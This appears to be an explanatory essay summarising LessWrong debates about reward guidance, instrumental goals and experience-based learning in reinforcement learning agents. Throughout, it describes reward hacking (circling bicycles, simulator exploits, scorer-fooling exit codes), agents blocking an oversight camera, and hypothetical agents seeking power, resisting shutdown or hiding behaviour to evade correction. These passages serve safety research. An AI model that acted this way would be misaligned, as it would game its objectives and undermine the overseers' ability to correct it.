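porby imagines two ways to train a two-legged walker to climb a mountain 15 kilometres to the east. With a distant reward, the walker earns nothing until it has climbed the mountain. With a detailed reward, it gets a score at every step that takes account of the slightest misplacement of a toe.

If training with the distant reward somehow succeeded, the walker might not have learned to walk at all. It might have found a flaw in the physics simulation that launches it across the world. The detailed reward leaves much less choice. But the distant reward would almost certainly teach the walker nothing, because it would never reach the mountain by chance. The argument has three premises and a conclusion:

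1. A distant reward alone permits many different solutions.
2. Without guidance, training can't find any of them with a feasible amount of computation.
3. Whatever makes training work, such as shaping, a structured environment or a world model, also narrows the range of solutions.
4. Practical reinforcement learning is therefore less unpredictable than the abstract case suggests.

porby concludes that developers should take care over what they reinforce but needn't avoid reinforcement learning altogether. The label says little about the risk, since one could in principle choose rewards that reproduce the updates of ordinary supervised training. What matters is how much room the optimiser (the procedure that searches for a better policy) has to find solutions its designers didn't intend.

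Ryan Greenblatt told Leong that with less reinforcement learning, developers might need a more intelligent model to get the same useful work, which could be more dangerous. He would rather they cut back on training that rewards strategies people can't understand, or that uses outcome rewards the model regularly exploits.

### Testing the premises

The conclusion follows from the premises, but it is only a comparison with porby's extreme case, an impossibly powerful computer that tries every policy and keeps the one with the highest score. If guidance rules out 99.9% of a million policies, 1,000 remain, and the conclusion holds even if nobody can tell which of them training will produce. The remaining policies could also be worse on average than the ones ruled out.

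Premise 1 is true of the mountain, but not because the reward is rare. A combination lock also gives a rare reward, yet it has only one solution. The simulated bicycle was at first rewarded frequently for progress, and it could still circle forever. porby's detailed reward restricts the walker because it specifies how to walk. Researchers could test how much a reward restricts behaviour by training many policies on it from different starting points and comparing those that score equally well.

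The evidence on premise 2 comes from calculations of how often chance would produce a success and from experiments that remove the guidance. The calculation for collecting a first log in Minecraft supports the premise. But the premise becomes true by definition if any success can be called guided after the fact. For example, OpenAI shaped the reward for its main Dota 2 agent, while other agents in side experiments learned from wins alone. Self-play still gave those agents evenly matched opponents, which could also count as guidance. A fair test would list the guidance before the run, remove it and allow much more computation.

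The number of attempts also changes what is feasible. A success rate of one in a million is almost useless with 10,000 attempts, but gives about 100 successes in 100 million.

Premise 3 is the weakest. Potential-based shaping can speed up learning a great deal without changing which policies are optimal, so guidance doesn't have to narrow the set of best solutions. It may still affect which policy training reaches. Other kinds of guidance add unwanted solutions. A careless bonus makes it worthwhile for an agent to go in circles, a learned simulator can allow successes that would be impossible in reality, and pretraining can teach a coding agent the exit code that makes a scorer wrongly record a success.

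There is also contrary evidence, such as AlphaStar, whose training on human games seems to have kept its control of units close to a person's. Success rates show whether guidance helped, but not whether anyone could have foreseen the result. To test directly whether guidance makes results predictable, researchers would have to compare the range of behaviours with and without it, or write down predictions before training.

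### Enough guidance to learn, enough freedom to surprise

Steven Byrnes, who works full-time on the safety of reinforcement learning agents, agrees with porby that a tightly guided search works and produces fairly predictable strategies. He also agrees that a completely unguided search would produce surprising strategies but doesn't work in practice. But he argues that designers don't have to choose between these extremes, because a system can have enough structure to learn and enough freedom to find solutions its programmers never imagined.

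Byrnes gives the example of MuZero, which learned its own model of each game. Someone who reads its source code can predict that it will probably find winning strategies, but not what they will be. Similarly, he argues, nobody could have worked out from the structure of the brain and its learning rules that a human civilisation would invent nuclear weapons.

porby agrees that MuZero's strategies are unpredictable, but distinguishes knowing a system's strategies from knowing the scope of its optimisation. The rules of chess and the way MuZero models the game give good reason to think that training won't turn it into a general intelligence with goals outside the game. Byrnes replies that this reassurance would not extend to a system that could learn an open-ended model of the world and of itself. porby accepts that such systems would be more worrying, so the two disagree less than it first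 appears. MuZero's limits come mostly from the game, and a similar learning method in a less restricted environment would not inherit them.

Byrnes also objects that premise 2 clearly applies only to current techniques. Future methods might build world models and shape rewards automatically, and an agent could then solve hard problems in unexpected ways without a person guiding it. porby counts such methods as guidance too, since a search directed by a strong language model, for example, is still far from trying every policy. This broader definition preserves premise 2 but makes premise 3 harder to defend, because automatic guidance may narrow the search in a direction that no person chose or understands.

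### Written and learned guidance

Guidance that people wrote and guidance that a system learned therefore need different checks. Rewards written by a language model and the environment's own rules are separate cases.

| Source of guidance | Example | What people can check before training | What remains hard to predict |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | Dota 2 reward table | Every event and amount | How an agent will combine them |
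| The environment | Rules of Go | Legal moves and the winner | The winning strategies |
| A language model | Shaping code for a grid world | The finished code | Its effect on the policy |
| Training data | Pretrained policy or video simulator | The data and samples of the output | Behaviour in situations nobody sampled |

People who can read a reward function can still mispredict what the agent will learn from it. Randløv and Alstrøm wrote the reward that led their bicycle to ride in circles, though a person can trace the circling to one missing penalty. When a box teleported into their robot's hand, Amigo and colleagues had no such reward term to inspect, and they found the error by watching what the policy did.

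Guidance learned from people doing the task can still make behaviour more predictable, because a policy that stays close to human play will probably do roughly what people do. This prediction becomes less reliable as training moves the policy away from its starting point or into situations the human data didn't cover.

### Sparse rewards and instrumental goals

Some unexpected behavior would be dangerous. Safety researchers worry that capable agents will tend to seek money and computing power and avoid being switched off, because doing so would help with many different goals. These are called instrumental goals, meaning goals an agent pursues because they help with another goal.

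In *Instrumentality makes agents agenty*, porby argues that training on long tasks with a reward at the end encourages instrumental behaviour, because nearly everything the agent does has to be an intermediate step. Pretraining scores a language model immediately on each token it predicts, and the model can't make later tokens easier by changing the text it has to predict. If a critic instead scores a long passage that the model wrote, and training credits the early tokens with that score, this encourages the model to choose early tokens that set up a good ending. porby calls this tendency instrumentality and describes it as "space in which the optimizer can run free."

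Counting options shows why some instrumental goals might be common. Suppose an agent can reach one outcome by going left and either of two others by going right. If all rankings of the three outcomes are equally likely, the best one lies to the right two-thirds of the time. With 500 outcomes on the right and still one on the left, the figure is 99.8%. An agent with a randomly chosen goal would therefore usually do best by keeping its options open. But designers don't choose rewards at random, and trained policies are often far from optimal.

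In another LessWrong discussion, one commenter doubted that sparse rewards would lead to extreme power-seeking. If a task lasted one to ten years and gave a reward only at the end, training would take too long, and AIs trained with denser feedback would become powerful first. The denser feedback would also constrain those AIs' instrumental goals. Another participant replied that sparse rewards need not come so late. A language model could learn from complete formal proofs or from winning text-based games, much as a chess program learns from wins.

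The commenter answered that chess programs have been superhuman for years without seeking power in the world. This shows that a sparse reward isn't enough to produce power-seeking, but a chess program can only choose chess moves. Within the game, it will give up a piece for a later advantage. A language model with access to computers and people can take many more instrumental steps.

Sparse rewards aren't necessary either. An agent that earns a small reward every minute has a reason to keep running if training gives its earlier actions credit for those later rewards. So how far back training assigns credit and what the agent can do seem to matter more than how rare the reward is. In MONA's grid world, agents that optimised over more steps learned to block the camera while the fully short-sighted agent didn't, which is a small piece of evidence for this. Similar experiments that varied reward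 frequency and horizon separately in richer environments would help settle the dispute.

### Learning from experience instead of people

In *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025), David Silver, who led much of DeepMind's work on game-playing programs, and Richard Sutton argue for giving agents considerably more freedom. They think human data can make AI competent at many things but probably can't make it superhuman in many important fields. They expect future agents to learn mostly from long streams of their own experience, act directly in the world, and perhaps reason in ways that don't resemble human language.

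Their main example is AlphaProof, a DeepMind system that reached medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. It started with about 100,000 human-written formal proofs, then generated 100 million more using a program that checks proofs. Humans contributed little of its data, but the checker gave it an unusually exact reward. AlphaProof is therefore weaker evidence for tasks such as improving someone's health, where no program can verify success.

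For such tasks, Silver and Sutton propose grounded rewards, which depend on the consequences of an action. A person who eats a cake and reports how it tasted gives a grounded reward, while an expert who rates the recipe without baking it judges in advance. Silver and Sutton argue that advance judgement limits an agent to strategies the expert can appreciate. MONA has the same limit, as a deliberate trade-off for safety.

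Some LessWrong commenters think human priors are needed only until researchers learn how to train from scratch. They point out that AlphaGo began with human games but its successors did not. *The Alberta Plan for AI Research* (2022) gives a reason to expect this pattern, arguing that methods built on human input typically don't benefit from more computing power the way learning from ordinary experience does. Others reply that open-ended tasks have so many possible solutions that human examples may still be needed to direct the search.

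DreamerV3 did without human recordings of Minecraft, but Dreamer 4 returned to them, so work on Minecraft doesn't show a steady move away from human data. R1-Zero still relied on pretraining on human text. If human priors turn out to be temporary, predictions based on how people behave will become less useful, and any remaining guidance will come from the environment, the reward and what the agent has learned for itself.

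Silver and Sutton are both pursuing this approach. According to *Era of Experience* (2026), a blog post, Silver has left DeepMind to found a company, Ineffable Intelligence. Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed* reports that Sutton has cofounded Oak Lab to build agents that never stop learning. Sutton and Javed argue that the world is far more complex than any agent or simulator, so an agent has to keep updating its approximations. This constant updating would make its behaviour harder to predict, because a safety test examines the policy on one day, and the agent may have learned something different a month later.

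### Whether the plan would produce the intended motives

Silver and Sutton suggest keeping such agents under human direction with a reward function that is itself a neural network. If a user asked to get fitter, for example, the network would combine heart rate, sleep and step counts into a reward, and the user's feedback would then adjust the network. In this two-level process, the agent optimises measurements from the world, while the reward function changes to improve the user's satisfaction, so a small amount of human data could direct a great deal of learning.

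Byrnes agrees that agents of this kind are likely to be built, but argues that the plan would not give them the motives their designers want. An agent rewarded for its user's fitness might earn the most reward by forcing the user to exercise. Letting feedback choose among many reward functions doesn't help if every one of them would lead a sufficiently capable agent to do something harmful. Byrnes gives examples to support that condition but hasn't proved it. The proposal is brief, so he also had to guess at its details, and a flexible network could represent more than the weighted list of measurements he considers. But as the network becomes more flexible, more of the guidance is learned and people can check less of it in advance.

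He adds that a perfect reward would not be enough. Many agents choose plans with a learned estimate of future reward, and that estimate can be wrong in a new situation. He compares this to people who avoid an addictive drug because they don't want to become addicted, even though taking it would feel rewarding. The reward corrects the estimate only after the agent has acted, which is too late if the agent has copied itself elsewhere or changed its own reward function.

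Silver and Sutton acknowledge that long-running agents would give people fewer chances to intervene and might be harder to interpret, but they argue that people could often correct a faulty reward gradually. For example, if an agent was making too many paperclips, signs of human concern could change its reward before it used up the Earth's resources. They don't claim this guarantees good behaviour.

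Byrnes expects correction to work well for some time, as it does when researchers notice a boat going in circles and change its reward. He thinks it will fail once an agent can foresee the correction and plan around it, for instance by hiding its behaviour. Success with today's agents can't settle this disagreement, because both sides predict it. More relevant evidence would come from agents that know how their developers will correct them and have a chance to prevent it. Even then, good behaviour would be reassuring only if the agents could evade correction.

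### Research on reward functions

Byrnes wants researchers to treat reward function design as its own field. He estimates that a 300-page textbook on reinforcement learning might have a few paragraphs on what the reward should be, with the rest on how to maximize it. Yet a tiny change to the reward can completely change the result. If AlphaZero earned +1 for losing and −1 for winning, the same algorithm would become extremely good at losing.

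Some rewards also differ in practice from what their designers intend. A penalty for misbehaviour applies only when someone or something detects it, so it is really a penalty for getting caught. Byrnes would include shaping, curiosity rewards and methods that infer people's goals from their behaviour in the new field, but doubts that existing ideas are enough. He also proposes studying how the brain's innate rewards lead many people to care about others and follow social norms. He has hypotheses about this but no finished design, and thinks a solution probably exists.

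One commenter objected that no single reward is likely to remain safe under heavy optimisation, and that pretraining, limits on the environment and tools for inspecting a model's reasoning also matter. Byrnes agreed that much else could go wrong. But the reward would matter more for the kind of agent that Silver and Sutton describe than it does for a language model, because much less of the agent's behaviour would come from human text.
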